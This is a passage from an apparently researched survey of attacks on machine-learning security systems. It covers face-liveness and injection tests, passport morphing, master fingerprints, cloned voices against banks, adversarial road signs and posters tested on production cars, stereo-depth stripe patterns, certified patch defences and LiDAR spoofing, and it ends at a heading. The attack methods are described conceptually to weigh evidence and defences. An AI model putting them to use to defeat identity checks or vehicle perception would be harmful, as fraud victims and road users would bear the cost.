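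One detector rejected no genuine users but accepted 43.8% of the stand-ins for injection attacks. Another accepted 32.0% and rejected 2.37% of genuine users. Both caught every case in which the phone lay still. The tests included no real injections, and an attacker holding a modified phone would supply genuine movement along with the false video. Motion data can therefore add to suspicion in some cases, but it can't show that an applicant is genuine.

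### The two error rates of attack detection

A liveness model makes two kinds of mistake, and an international standard gives each its own rate, as *A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) explains. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users whom it rejects as attackers:

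$$\mathrm{APCER}=\frac{\text{attacks accepted}}{\text{all attacks}},\qquad \mathrm{BPCER}=\frac{\text{genuine users rejected}}{\text{all genuine users}} .$$

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications, 100 of them attacks, and its liveness model has an APCER of 3% and a BPCER of 5%. The model stops 97 attackers and lets 3 through. It also rejects 495 of the 9,900 honest applicants, so only about one in six of the 592 people it turns away is an attacker. If the bank loosens the threshold until the BPCER drops to 1%, it rejects only 99 honest applicants, but the APCER will go up. At an APCER of 20%, the bank would open 20 fraudulent accounts.

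Neither rate means much alone, since a model that rejects everybody has an APCER of zero. An average across attack types can also mislead. Suppose a tester tries 80 printed photographs and 20 masks, and the model stops every photograph but only half the masks. The overall APCER is 10%, but an attacker who chooses a mask would succeed half the time.

BPCER also varies with the conditions. Howard and colleagues, a team from the contractor SAIC and the US Department of Homeland Security, photographed 634 paid volunteers with three phone models and ran the pictures through nine commercial passive systems. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of genuine users. In office light, with staff guiding the volunteers, seven of the nine systems kept BPCER below 3% on every phone. Only four did when an app took the picture automatically, and only one did in dim light. The worst system rejected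 no genuine iPhone users in office light but 66% of them in the dark.

This experiment involved no attacks, but it is still relevant to security. Genuine users far outnumber attackers, so a bank hears complaints about rejected selfies long before it learns of the fraud. Howard and colleagues warn that operators may respond by making the system less strict, which also weakens it in good light.

### What the Homeland Security tests found

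The Department of Homeland Security has run two rounds of tests at its Maryland Test Facility on products for remote identity checks. Vendors submit systems, and the department publishes the results under code names. The 2024 round was called the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, and the 2025 round was called the Remote Identity Validation Rally, or RIVR. Both rounds tested document checks, face matching and liveness detection separately. In the second round, the department set a minimum "threshold" and a stricter "goal" for each measure.

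| Part of the check | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Document | 12 systems, detailed results unpublished | 7 systems, 1 met every threshold |
| Selfie match | 16 systems, 9 failed to match under 1% of genuine users | 16 systems, 10 met every threshold and 5 every goal |
| Active liveness | 6 systems, 2 stopped every attack | 6 systems, 3 met at least the APCER threshold |
| Passive liveness | 15 systems, 2 stopped every attack | 12 systems, 1 met the APCER threshold |

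Document checks had the worst results. Testers in the 2025 round used real licences from Maryland and California, and fakes supplied with the help of a Homeland Security forensic laboratory. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, the system that rejected the fewest real documents, 0.6%, accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Another rejected more than 97% of real documents and accepted over 10% of fakes, so it was more likely to accept a fake than a real licence. Document checks matter because a forger can put his own portrait on a fake card, and even a perfect face matcher would then accept him.

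Face matching worked much better, at least against random strangers. The company Paravision reported 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons between different people, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. But impostors who demographically resembled the victim raised the median system's false match rate about elevenfold. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that only seven of the 16 systems kept that rate acceptable against such impostors. Three vendors' systems missed more than half of the genuine matches.

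The 2024 round tested liveness detection with 660 people and more than 1,200 presentation attacks. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports a median error rate of 2% on screen and printout attacks, with one system at 88%. Active systems accepted between 41% and 94% of genuine users, and made errors with 20% of people aged 46 and over, compared with 9% of younger adults. The median passive system made no errors with genuine users.

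The passive systems looked worse in 2025, when the department measured them against fixed limits. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of the 12 met the threshold for rejecting few genuine users, but only one met the threshold for accepting few attacks. This pattern is consistent with vendors tuning their products for convenience. Paravision's system, the one that met the attack threshold, had an APCER of 1.7% and a BPCER below 0.5%. An active system from Idemia Public Security also met every threshold, with an APCER of 3.3% and a BPCER of 4.8%, and took 23 seconds on average.

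A bank choosing a product can't simply look up the other products' results, because the code names let vendors decide whether to reveal them. Vendors with good results have more reason to do so, so the products known by name are probably better than the field as a whole.

None of the published liveness figures cover injection. The 2025 liveness phase targeted people using high-resolution photographs, displays, face masks and similar techniques, according to Intelligence Community News' *DHS announces phase 3 of RIVR*. Kimery (2026), in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*, reports that in September 2026 DHS extended RIVR to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents. It opened applications in stages for document validation, selfie matching and attack detection, and added a part for sharing deepfake data. Document tests still use real and counterfeit cards photographed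 with smartphones, according to Singal (2026), in *Inside DHS's RIVR*.

Testing for injection needs a different method from testing with masks, because the tester has to interfere with the phone or its software rather than use it as a customer would. The result depends on how much interference the rules allow. The methods are still under development. Michigan Tech's *PREP0003810 Research Associate* (2026) advertised a full-time post at NIST in April 2026 for a senior researcher to evaluate and advance the measurement of real-time deepfake detection and injection prevention.

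### Tests in which every attack failed

Vendors often announce perfect scores. Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reports that Idemia Public Security's injection detector blocked every attack in an October 2026 evaluation by the testing laboratory BixeLab. Identy.io's press release *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) cites an earlier test by the laboratory iBeta in which the company's product accepted no attacks and rejected no genuine users.

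Vendors commonly pay for laboratory tests of this kind, but an accredited laboratory would risk its reputation by reporting false results. A pass shows that one version of a product, in one configuration, stopped a defined set of attacks. European rules now require some identity services to have their injection detection tested independently. A buyer who insists on such a test will at least exclude products that fail against printed photographs or well-known injection tools.

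The value of a perfect score depends first on the number of attempts. If each attack independently has a probability $p$ of success, the chance that all $n$ attempts fail is $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 2% and $n$ at 150, that is about 5%. So a product that lets through one attack in 50 could still stop all 150 attacks in a test, and ruling out a rate above 1% with similar confidence takes about 300 failed attempts. A fraudster who can open a new application every few minutes will get past a product with a 1% weakness quite soon.

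Adding more attempts to a test doesn't help if they are all familiar kinds of attack, because the calculation only holds if future attacks resemble those in the test. Real attackers look for kinds that the laboratory left out. In the previous section, a model retrained to withstand coloured light was fooled by new colours when the researchers repeated their search. A vendor can also choose which version to submit, fix it after a failure, try again, and publish only the passing result.

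Identy.io's results show how test conditions affect the score. In the Homeland Security test, its product again accepted no attacks, including a class that requires specialised hardware and considerable resources. The company says no other system in the 2025 evaluation matched this. But the BPCER, which was zero at iBeta, was 3.4% on Android phones and about 6% on iPhones, just above the department's 5% limit. The versions tested may have differed, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a bank that planned its customer service around the iBeta result would expect no wrongly rejected customers, while the Homeland Security rates imply hundreds in every 10,000.

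### One passport for two people

A chip signature proves that nobody has changed the portrait since the passport office issued it, but it doesn't help if the portrait was false from the start. In a morphing attack, software blends photographs of two people into one face that resembles both. An accomplice with a clean record applies for a passport with the blended picture, and the clerk approves it because it looks enough like the applicant. The passport is genuine, and either person can then use it. Researchers introduced the attack in 2014, according to *Arc2Morph* (2026), which describes it as among the most challenging threats to face recognition in electronic identity documents.

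The arithmetic of embeddings shows why a blend can match twice. Let $a$ and $b$ be the embeddings of two strangers, each scaled to length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0. An ideal blend has the embedding halfway between them, $m=(a+b)/\sqrt2$, and its similarity to each is

$$s(m,a)=s(m,b)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx0.71 .$$

The camera at the gate takes a new photograph, which never matches the old one perfectly. If it scores 0.7 against the traveller's own portrait and 0 against the other person's, it scores $0.7/\sqrt2\approx0.49$ against the blend. The hypothetical system in the previous section, which had a threshold of 0.4, would admit both people. Real blends are rarely exactly halfway between the two faces, so researchers record separately how often the more similar and the less similar person gets through, as in *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition*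 (2026). The rate for the less similar person matters more, because the two can share a passport only if both get through.

A more accurate matcher is still vulnerable to blended photographs. If a better network raises the score for new photographs of the same person from 0.7 to 0.9, the score against the blend also rises, from 0.49 to 0.64. The operator could raise the threshold above 0.64, but would then reject some honest travellers whose passport photographs are nearly ten years old. NIST's measurements fit this reasoning. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* describes graphs that the NIST researcher Mei Ngan presented in 2026. Over seven years, leading developers' algorithms had become much better at recognising people, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little, if at all.

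The simplest remedy for blended photographs is for an official to take the picture at the passport office, which leaves the applicant no chance to blend it. In *Considerations for Implementing Morph Detection in Operations*, Ngan and Grother (2025) say the threat arises in systems that let applicants submit their own photographs, and that trusted photo capture reduces it significantly. Taking pictures in person requires money and staff time, and passports issued under older rules remain valid for years.

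Where applicants still supply their own photographs, a morph detector can examine them, though at the time of application it may have only one photograph to work with. CADE's *NIST issues guidelines to detect fake face photos and prevent identity fraud* notes that accuracy can then be high if the detector was trained on morphs made with the same software, but falls sharply with unfamiliar software. At a border, the detector can also compare the portrait with a fresh photograph of the traveller, which helps because the fresh photograph should not contain features of the other person in the morph.

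NIST's *FRVT MORPH* (2020) uses the same two error rates as liveness tests, APCER for missed morphs and BPCER for genuine photographs wrongly flagged. Because morphs are rare, whether a detector is practical depends on its BPCER. If 10 of 100,000 applications contain a morph, and a detector misses 20% of morphs and flags 1% of genuine photographs, staff receive about 1,008 alerts, of which 8 are correct. That is workable only if staff treat an alert as a reason to look again. Ngan and Grother judge some detectors accurate enough to be useful, and include guidance on investigating a suspect photograph. NIST's *FATE MORPH* has since added a test of "demorphing", in which an algorithm tries to recover the original faces from the blend, which could give an investigator a lead on the second person.

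### Fingerprints that match many people

A morph is made to match two particular people, but fingerprint researchers asked whether a single artificial print could match a large share of the population. The idea came from the small sensors on phones, which capture only part of a finger. A phone therefore stores several partial prints at enrolment and unlocks if a new one matches any of them. Partial prints contain less detail than full ones, which makes false matches more likely, and storing several increases the risk further, as in a gallery search.

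In *MasterPrint* (2017), Roy, Memon and Ross searched for partial fingerprints that happened to match many people, and improved them with small computed changes. A set of five matched about 26% of people in a collection with 12 partial prints per finger and about 65% in a collection with 80. In *DeepMasterPrints* (2018), some of the same researchers trained a neural network to generate realistic fingerprint images. They used an evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the most successful candidates, to find the network inputs whose prints matched the most people.

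At a false match rate of 0.1% per comparison, one of these generated prints matched more than a fifth of the people in a test collection. If each of a person's 12 stored prints had an independent 0.1% chance of matching a stranger's print, only about 1.2% of people would match ($1-0.999^{12}$). At a looser false match rate of 1%, the best generated print matched about three quarters of people, and at a stricter 0.01%, it matched only about one in a hundred.

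Both teams compared image files using fingerprint-matching software. Neither made a fake finger and pressed it on a phone, where it would have had to get past the sensor, any liveness test and the limit on attempts. As with faces, the false match rate understates the chances of an attacker who can search for an unusually common pattern. In the Homeland Security tests, demographically similar impostors also did better than the rate suggested, without any computation.

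### Cloned voices

Some banks recognise customers by voice over the phone. Speaker verification works much like face matching, but with embeddings computed from voice recordings. A voice-cloning model can produce new sentences in somebody's voice from a short sample, and many people have such samples online. The bank controls only its own end of the call, so an attacker can feed the cloned speech directly into the line without using a loudspeaker or microphone.

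Since 2015, public competitions called ASVspoof have tested software that tries to tell genuine speech from fake. The organisers publish recordings for training, then score entries on a test set that includes fakes made with methods absent from the training recordings. They often report an equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes accepted equals the share of genuine recordings rejected. Random guessing gives a rate of 50%.

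In the 2019 ASVspoof competition, the best entry had an equal error rate of 0.22% on synthetic and converted speech. In 2021 the organisers sent the speech through telephone and internet connections, and the best result was 1.32%. A new track that year used speech compressed as it would be on social media and included fakes from other collections. The best entry there scored 15.64%. *ASVspoof 5* (2024) used far more speakers and included adversarial examples for the first time. The best detector allowed to use outside training data had an equal error rate of about 2.6%, while the best one restricted to the competition's own data had about 8.6%.

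The recordings differed from year to year, so these figures don't form a trend, but they show that a detector can score almost perfectly and then fail when the recordings change. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) reported a similar result on a collection of fakes that had circulated online in 2024. Open-source audio detectors scored 48% lower on these fakes than on older test sets by a standard measure of accuracy. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of trained human analysts. Audio on a bank's phone line differs from audio on social media in noise and distortion, but a bank also faces new cloning software that its detector wasn't trained on.

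Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo attacked complete voice authentication systems in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023). Their program altered cloned speech to remove the features that detectors use to recognise it. It succeeded against the less sophisticated systems up to 99% of the time within six attempts. A single four-second attempt against Amazon Connect, a commercial call-centre service, succeeded 10% of the time, and the rate rose above 40% in under 30 seconds. Six independent attempts at 10% each would give 47%, so most of that increase could have come from repeated attempts, and a caller who gets only one before a human operator takes over is a much smaller threat.

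In 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox used a synthetic copy of his own voice to get through the automated phone line of the British bank Lloyds and reach his account details. The line also asked for his date of birth, which a criminal can often find out. One reporter calling about his own account can't establish how often strangers would succeed, but his test covered the bank's whole live process, unlike tests that score a detector on a set of recordings.

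### Fraud figures from vendors and from other sources

Tests measure how often an attack works when someone tries it, but not how often criminals try. Most figures on attempts come from companies that sell protection. For example, *Deepfakes are overwhelming businesses unprepared to deal with AI threat* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the voice-security company Pindrop found that 93% of business leaders fear they are unprepared for deepfake attacks. That figure measures worry, and it would be just as high if a few widely reported cases had frightened everyone.

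Counts of blocked attacks are more informative, but a company can count only the attacks it notices. ID.me's 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020, for example, are only the ones the company caught. A better detector raises the count even when the number of criminals stays the same, and losses can grow while the count falls if attackers switch to a method the detector misses. A large percentage increase may also start from a tiny base or reflect new customers in a riskier business.

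Companies also differ in what they count as a deepfake. One may include any altered selfie, while another includes only live face swaps. *Beyond ‘deepfake’* (Singal, 2026) reports that the identity company Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo published a shared classification of selfie fraud in September 2026. If other companies adopt it, their figures will at least become comparable.

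Authorities offer less evidence, but they have no detectors to sell. The US Treasury's financial-crime unit, FinCEN, said in November 2024 that banks had been filing more reports of suspected deepfakes since 2023, often involving altered or AI-generated identity documents. It gave no total, and the banks could report only what they had spotted. A Chinese case is firmer evidence of injection. According to a public catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the US research organisation MITRE, two people replaced a phone's camera feed with manipulated video to pass the face check in a local government tax system. They began in 2018, issued invoices through a shell company, and collected about $77 million.

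## Altered road signs tested on cars already on sale

Someone who wants to deceive passing cars usually has to change what stands at the roadside, because they can't feed false video into the cars as an impostor can with a bank's app. Many new cars read traffic signs with a camera behind the windscreen. Some only show the sign to the driver, while others also react to it automatically. A few research teams have tested altered signs on cars already on sale, and their attacks ranged from almost complete failure to success in nearly every run.

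### The stop-sign stickers

The best-known experiment in this field used a few black and white stickers on a stop sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) computed the sticker pattern with a method called Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). Like the method behind the toy turtle, RP2 searches for a pattern that works on average across many viewing conditions. The team used photographs of a real sign from different distances and angles, as well as simulated distortions. They limited the pattern to printable colours, as in the eyeglasses experiment, and to an area shaped like graffiti, which drivers often see and ignore.

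The team attacked two sign classifiers it had built. In the laboratory, the first classified the stickered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit from all 15 camera positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet. The team then drove past the sign at up to 20 mph with a phone camera on the car, and the classifier made the same mistake in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Stickers computed for the second classifier succeeded in 80% of the laboratory positions and 87.5% of the sampled frames.

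The experiment tested two classifiers that the researchers had full access to, not any car's own sign reader. The researchers cropped every picture by hand so that the sign filled it. With rougher, partly random crops, the share of pictures misread as the intended wrong sign fell to about 70% for one classifier and 60% for the other.

Cropping matters because a classifier only labels the picture it is given, while a car first needs a detector to find the sign in a whole street scene. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos of the altered signs. Both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues argued that a detector never frames a sign exactly the same way twice, so a pattern would have to work despite constant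 shifts and changes of size. They saw no evidence that such a pattern existed.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) adapted RP2 to lower a detector's highest stop-sign score anywhere in the scene, across varied sign sizes and positions. Outdoors, the resulting stickers hid a stop sign from the YOLO detector in 63.5% of frames. A poster covering the whole sign hid it from YOLO in 72.5% of frames and from Faster R-CNN, a detector it was not designed to fool, in 40.2%. The team left tests on real autonomous vehicles to later work.

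In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at the car-electronics company Harman altered speed-limit signs to make a production car read a different number. They showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed them from several angles, and kept the roughly 100 that most reliably fooled a separate classifier. They then printed a selection and drove the car past them on a test track. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, including some that made its recognition system freeze for about a minute, and those signs worked on almost every lap. An attacker who skipped the screening and printed the first sign his program produced would probably have done much worse. The result also applies to only one car.

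### Thirty tests on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a broader test for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented 2023 and 2024 versions of four of these five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the team doesn't reveal which model it left out or which result belongs to which car.

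The team tested attacks that hide a sign, because these most directly defeat the purpose of a sign reader. They chose the three published methods that had already worked on unfamiliar models in the physical world: RP2, SIB (from *Seeing isn't Believing*, 2018) and FTE (2022). None of the three had public code, so the team rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. The rebuilt RP2 and FTE performed about as well as the originals on research models, and the rebuilt SIB performed better.

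Since the cars' software is secret, the team computed the patterns on two public detectors and relied on them to fool the cars too. They made altered versions of a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which gave five functions to attack. Three attack methods and two detectors brought the total to 30 combinations. The team drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

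The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked all three times in the other two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for the same attacks transferred to unfamiliar models. Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign function, one with RP2 and one with SIB. That function was therefore easier to fool than the research models, on which RP2's original transfer rate was 18.9%. The same car read all the altered speed-limit signs correctly. FTE failed on every car, although its inventors had reported success on a commercial vehicle.

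Three runs per combination are too few to rule out an occasional success, but the pattern across all 28 combinations is firmer evidence that these attacks don't work on cars in general. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every such car sold by five brands, and the team tested only one model from four of them.

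### Signs that stay in memory until the car has passed them

While looking for an explanation, Wang and colleagues found that most of the cars kept a sign in memory after it left view. They parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one to three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past its position. Three of the four cars treated the sign as still present in every trial. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds after it leaves view, but these cars dropped the sign only after passing its position, however long that took. The team calls this design spatial memorisation.

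This makes hiding a sign much harder, because a single successful detection during the approach is enough to put it into memory. It makes faking a sign easier for the same reason. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign on its way past. An attack that hides the sign with 90% success each time succeeds over the whole approach with probability

$$0.9^{10}\approx0.35 .$$

A fake sign that fools the car with only 10% probability each time gets into memory at least once with probability

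$$1-(1-0.1)^{10}\approx0.65 .$$

So the weak fake is nearly twice as likely to succeed as the strong disguise.

Real video frames are not independent, however. If all ten frames always gave the same result, the disguise would succeed 90% of the time and the fake only 10%. The actual success rates lie between these figures and those for independent frames.

The metric that Wang and colleagues propose treats longer stretches of road as the independent units. Let $d$ be the distance at which the car normally first detects the sign, $v$ its speed, and $t$ the time it needs to commit a sign to memory. The approach then contains $d/(vt)$ chances. The researchers divide the road into $n$ equal segments and measure the share of frames in which the attack works in each one, $f_i$ for hiding and $g_i$ for faking. The estimated success rates over the whole approach are

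$$\mathrm{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)},\qquad \mathrm{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-g_i)^{\,d/(nvt)} .$$

SysHA measures the system-level success of a hiding attack, and SysAA measures that of an appearing attack, which fakes a sign. The formulas still multiply probabilities as if they were independent, but they account for places along the road where the attack works poorly. Earlier papers, including *Seeing isn't Believing*, measured the share of all video frames in which the attack worked, which lets good results at one distance make up for bad ones at another.

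The team measured the three hiding attacks outdoors on research models and calculated both figures. They averaged SysHA over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memory times of up to a second.

| Hiding attack | Frames fooled, known model | SysHA, known model | Frames fooled, unfamiliar models | SysHA, unfamiliar models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
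| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2's average success rate masks a large difference between distances. Against the model it was designed for, RP2 hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car that stores the signs it detects would very likely register the sign at that closer range. The team also tested a version of SIB that uses a fake stop sign. It fooled the known model in only about a third as many frames as the hiding version, yet its estimated success over the whole approach was 87.6% on that model and 64.2% on unfamiliar models.

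Memory doesn't fully explain the results on the four cars. The one car without memory also resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the car that RP2 and SIB fooled had memory. Many of the attacks probably failed because they transferred poorly to the cars' own detectors.

The low test speed also helped the cars. By the formula, a car that first detects a sign at 50 metres and needs one second to store it has about 22 chances to do so at 5 mph, but only about three at 35 mph. An attack that hides the sign on 90% of those chances would keep it hidden for the whole approach 9% of the time at 5 mph and 71% of the time at 35 mph. The car-park results may therefore understate the risk on a normal road, at least for attacks that hide the sign most of the time.

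### Fake signs on two more cars

A test published a year later fits the prediction that faking is easier. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues used an image generator to make posters that people see as street art or advertisements but a detector identifies as a traffic sign. Their method, DiffSign, starts from a written description of a picture, such as a ghost painted on a sign-like shape. It then adjusts the picture until a public detector detects a sign, while a second model checks that the picture still matches the description.

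The team put posters 60 centimetres wide in front of or beside two commercial cars and drove each car past them ten times per arrangement. The cars displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs. Between runs, they moved the car away to make sure its memory was clear. Nobody tested sign-hiding attacks on these two cars, and DiffSign is a newer method, so the difference from the four-car study can't be attributed to memory alone.

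A run counted as a success if the sign appeared on the dashboard. The team used only a simulator to test whether either car would brake by itself. There, a fake stop sign made with DiffSign stopped the car in all ten runs, while three versions of older attacks never did. In outdoor measurements, a detector recognised the DiffSign poster from as far as 30 metres, compared with about 15 for SIB, which would give a car more time to react. The posters were more conspicuous than the researchers' description suggests. Of 121 people who saw the pictures, 21% took them for a real sign, but only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life.

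Hiding attacks have also improved on research models. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed a patch on two detectors at once to exploit weaknesses they share, then tested it on a third using a large collection of everyday photographs. On a common accuracy scale from 0 to 100, the third detector scored 52.1 when plain white patches covered the same parts of the objects, 37.5 with the best earlier patch, and 32.1 with the new one. The team also printed the patch and filmed it in real scenes, but gave only example pictures from those tests. How well it would work against a car with a memory is unknown.

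### Stripes that distort distance

Cameras can also measure distance, and here an attacker can exploit a weakness that predates neural networks. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side, and a nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one. If $s$ is the shift in pixels, $B$ the distance between the lenses and $F$ the focal length in pixels, the object's distance is

$$Z=\frac{FB}{s}.$$

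The software finds $s$ by looking for the point in the right image that best matches each point in the left one. A pattern that repeats every few pixels produces several equally good matches. For example, if a camera has $FB=300$ and an object is 20 metres away, the true shift is 15 pixels. If stripes on the object repeat every 5 pixels, shifts of 10 and 20 pixels fit just as well, and the software may calculate the distance as 30 metres or 15 metres.

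University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes experiments by Sara Rampazzi's group and two Japanese universities. They found that such patterns can trick several sensors, traditional matching software and AI models. When they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, a following car's perception system misjudged part of the vehicle as close enough to trigger automatic braking. The university gives no success rates, so it is unclear how reliably this works. Rampazzi points out that regular objects such as fences can cause the same error without an attacker.

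Small patches are harder to design than a fully striped surface. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that plain repetition inside a patch barely changed the result, with the model placing a patch 7 metres away at 7.1 metres. Stripes separated by gaps worked better and also fooled a commercial depth camera. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025), the pattern covers the whole surface of an object so that it works from more angles. A car that also has LiDAR can check the distance against a second measurement, although attackers can interfere with LiDAR too.

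For traditional software, the Florida group added a step that recognises repeated patterns and stops the program from choosing a wrong match. They also modified the AI models so that such patterns affect them differently. Because this defence deals with the cause, it should hold up better than training on more pictures of stripes. An attacker can always print stripes that the training pictures left out.

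### Defences inside the model

Training on attacks is nevertheless the most common way to harden a sign detector. In adversarial training, the developer looks for model weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d\in D} L\big(f_\theta(x+d),y\big)\Big].$$

The inner part is the attacker's search for the most harmful change $d$ within an allowed set $D$, and the outer part adjusts the model to withstand it. The inner search is difficult for road signs because a patch can appear almost anywhere in a scene and at any size. *IPG* (2025) describes computing a fresh patch at every training step as impractical for an object detector. Developers therefore train on a limited number of patches, and the hardened model may still fail against a new kind.

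Other defences try to clean the image, or remove suspicious areas from it, before it reaches the detector. Ma and colleagues tested several of them against DiffSign. Compressing or blurring the image stopped only some attacks. NutNet, a program that erases areas that look unnatural, reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. Another program, NAPGuard, preserved 97% of genuine detections but let 83% of the attacks through. DiffSign posters resemble ordinary pictures, so a filter strict enough to remove them also removes real signs.

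A defence can fail once attackers adapt to it, as with the coloured-light attack on face checks. Morgulis and colleagues report that a stronger attack published in 2016 broke every defence researchers had proposed until then. Ma and colleagues found a milder example in ContraNet, which checks for conflicts between what a picture shows and the label the detector gives it. ContraNet caught the DiffSign posters without lettering but missed versions with lettering, even though people might not be able to read the lettering.

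Certified defences try to end this cycle with a mathematical guarantee. PatchCleanser, a 2022 defence that Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, use as their benchmark, assumes that the attacker can add one patch of limited size anywhere in the picture. The defender prepares a set $\mathcal{M}$ of masks, blank rectangles placed so that any such patch would lie completely under at least one of them. An unaltered image $x$ with the correct label $y$ earns a certificate if

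$$f(x\odot M_1\odot M_2)=y\quad\text{for all } M_1,M_2\in\mathcal{M},$$

where $\odot M$ means covering the image with mask $M$. In use, the system tries each mask in turn. If all the answers agree, they are correct, because one of the masks must have covered the patch. If they disagree, the system adds a second mask to test the answers that differ from the majority. A correct answer obtained with the patch covered stays the same under every second mask, while a wrong one changes as soon as the second mask covers the patch. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker prints on the patch.

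PatchCleanser takes a lot of computing time because the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of masks. CertMask needs only one round of masking, so its computing time grows in proportion to the number of masks, and it certified up to 13.4% more images than PatchCleanser did.

A certificate of this kind covers an unaltered picture in a test collection, but a camera on the road may see a sign that somebody has already altered. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that earlier masking methods can never certify an altered picture that fools the underlying model. Its method tries up to four masks together and can certify such pictures. With patches 16 pixels wide, which cover about half a percent of a picture 224 pixels wide (a common size in such tests), it certified the correct answer for 35.1% of altered images in a standard collection, while the best earlier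 method certified none.

Several of the attacks on road signs fall outside these guarantees. The proofs assume a single patch, but the RP2 stickers for detectors were two separate bars. If a poster covers the entire sign, a mask that hides the poster also hides the sign. A mask may also hide all of a distant sign, because the sign can be smaller than the mask. The three masking methods protect classifiers that label a whole picture, like the one in the first sticker experiment, but a car needs a detector.

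Some certified methods guarantee only a warning that someone may have altered the picture. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) explains that these methods can provide their guarantee for more images than methods that must also recover the right answer. A warning helps an attentive driver, but a driverless car would still have to decide whether to stop.

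If a car remembers the signs it detects, a defence against hiding a sign needs to reveal it only once during the approach, so even an unreliable defence could help a great deal, but a defence against fake signs has to work at every moment when the car could store a detection. Comparing signs with a map might make it easier to catch a fake 5 km/h limit on a motorway. However, Wang and colleagues found 13 leading brands that offer sign recognition, and 12 of them mention only cameras as its source in their manuals and on their websites.

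## Lasers and mirrors against the LiDAR of driverless cars

Most robotaxis carry LiDAR as well as cameras. LiDAR measures distance directly and works in the dark. A pattern printed on a flat sign doesn't change how far away the sign is, so the attacks in the previous section mostly don't affect LiDAR. But a LiDAR sensor has to accept light from outside, so an attacker can shine a laser into it or use mirrors to redirect the sensor's own light.

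### How a pulse becomes a distance

The sensor sends out a short pulse of infrared laser light and times the echo. Light covers about 0.3 metres per nanosecond (a billionth of a second) and has to travel there and back, so an echo that returns after a time $\Delta t$ puts the object at a distance of

$$d=\frac{c\,\Delta t}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means 30 metres. If an attacker's pulse arrives after 100 nanoseconds and the sensor takes it for the echo, the sensor records a point at 15 metres instead. A typical sensor scans its surroundings ten times a second and produces a 3D cloud of points each time, in which a detector looks for cars and pedestrians.

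To add an object, the attacker times laser pulses so that the false points form a wall or a car. This requires knowing where the sensor is scanning at each moment, and many newer sensors randomize their timing to avoid interference, which makes the scan almost impossible to predict. To remove an object, the attacker can shift its points far away, or so close that the sensor discards them, but this needs the same precise timing. A cruder method, high-frequency removal, doesn't require predicting the scan, so random timing doesn't stop it. It floods the sensor with rapid pulses until the points on the real object scatter into noise.

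### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

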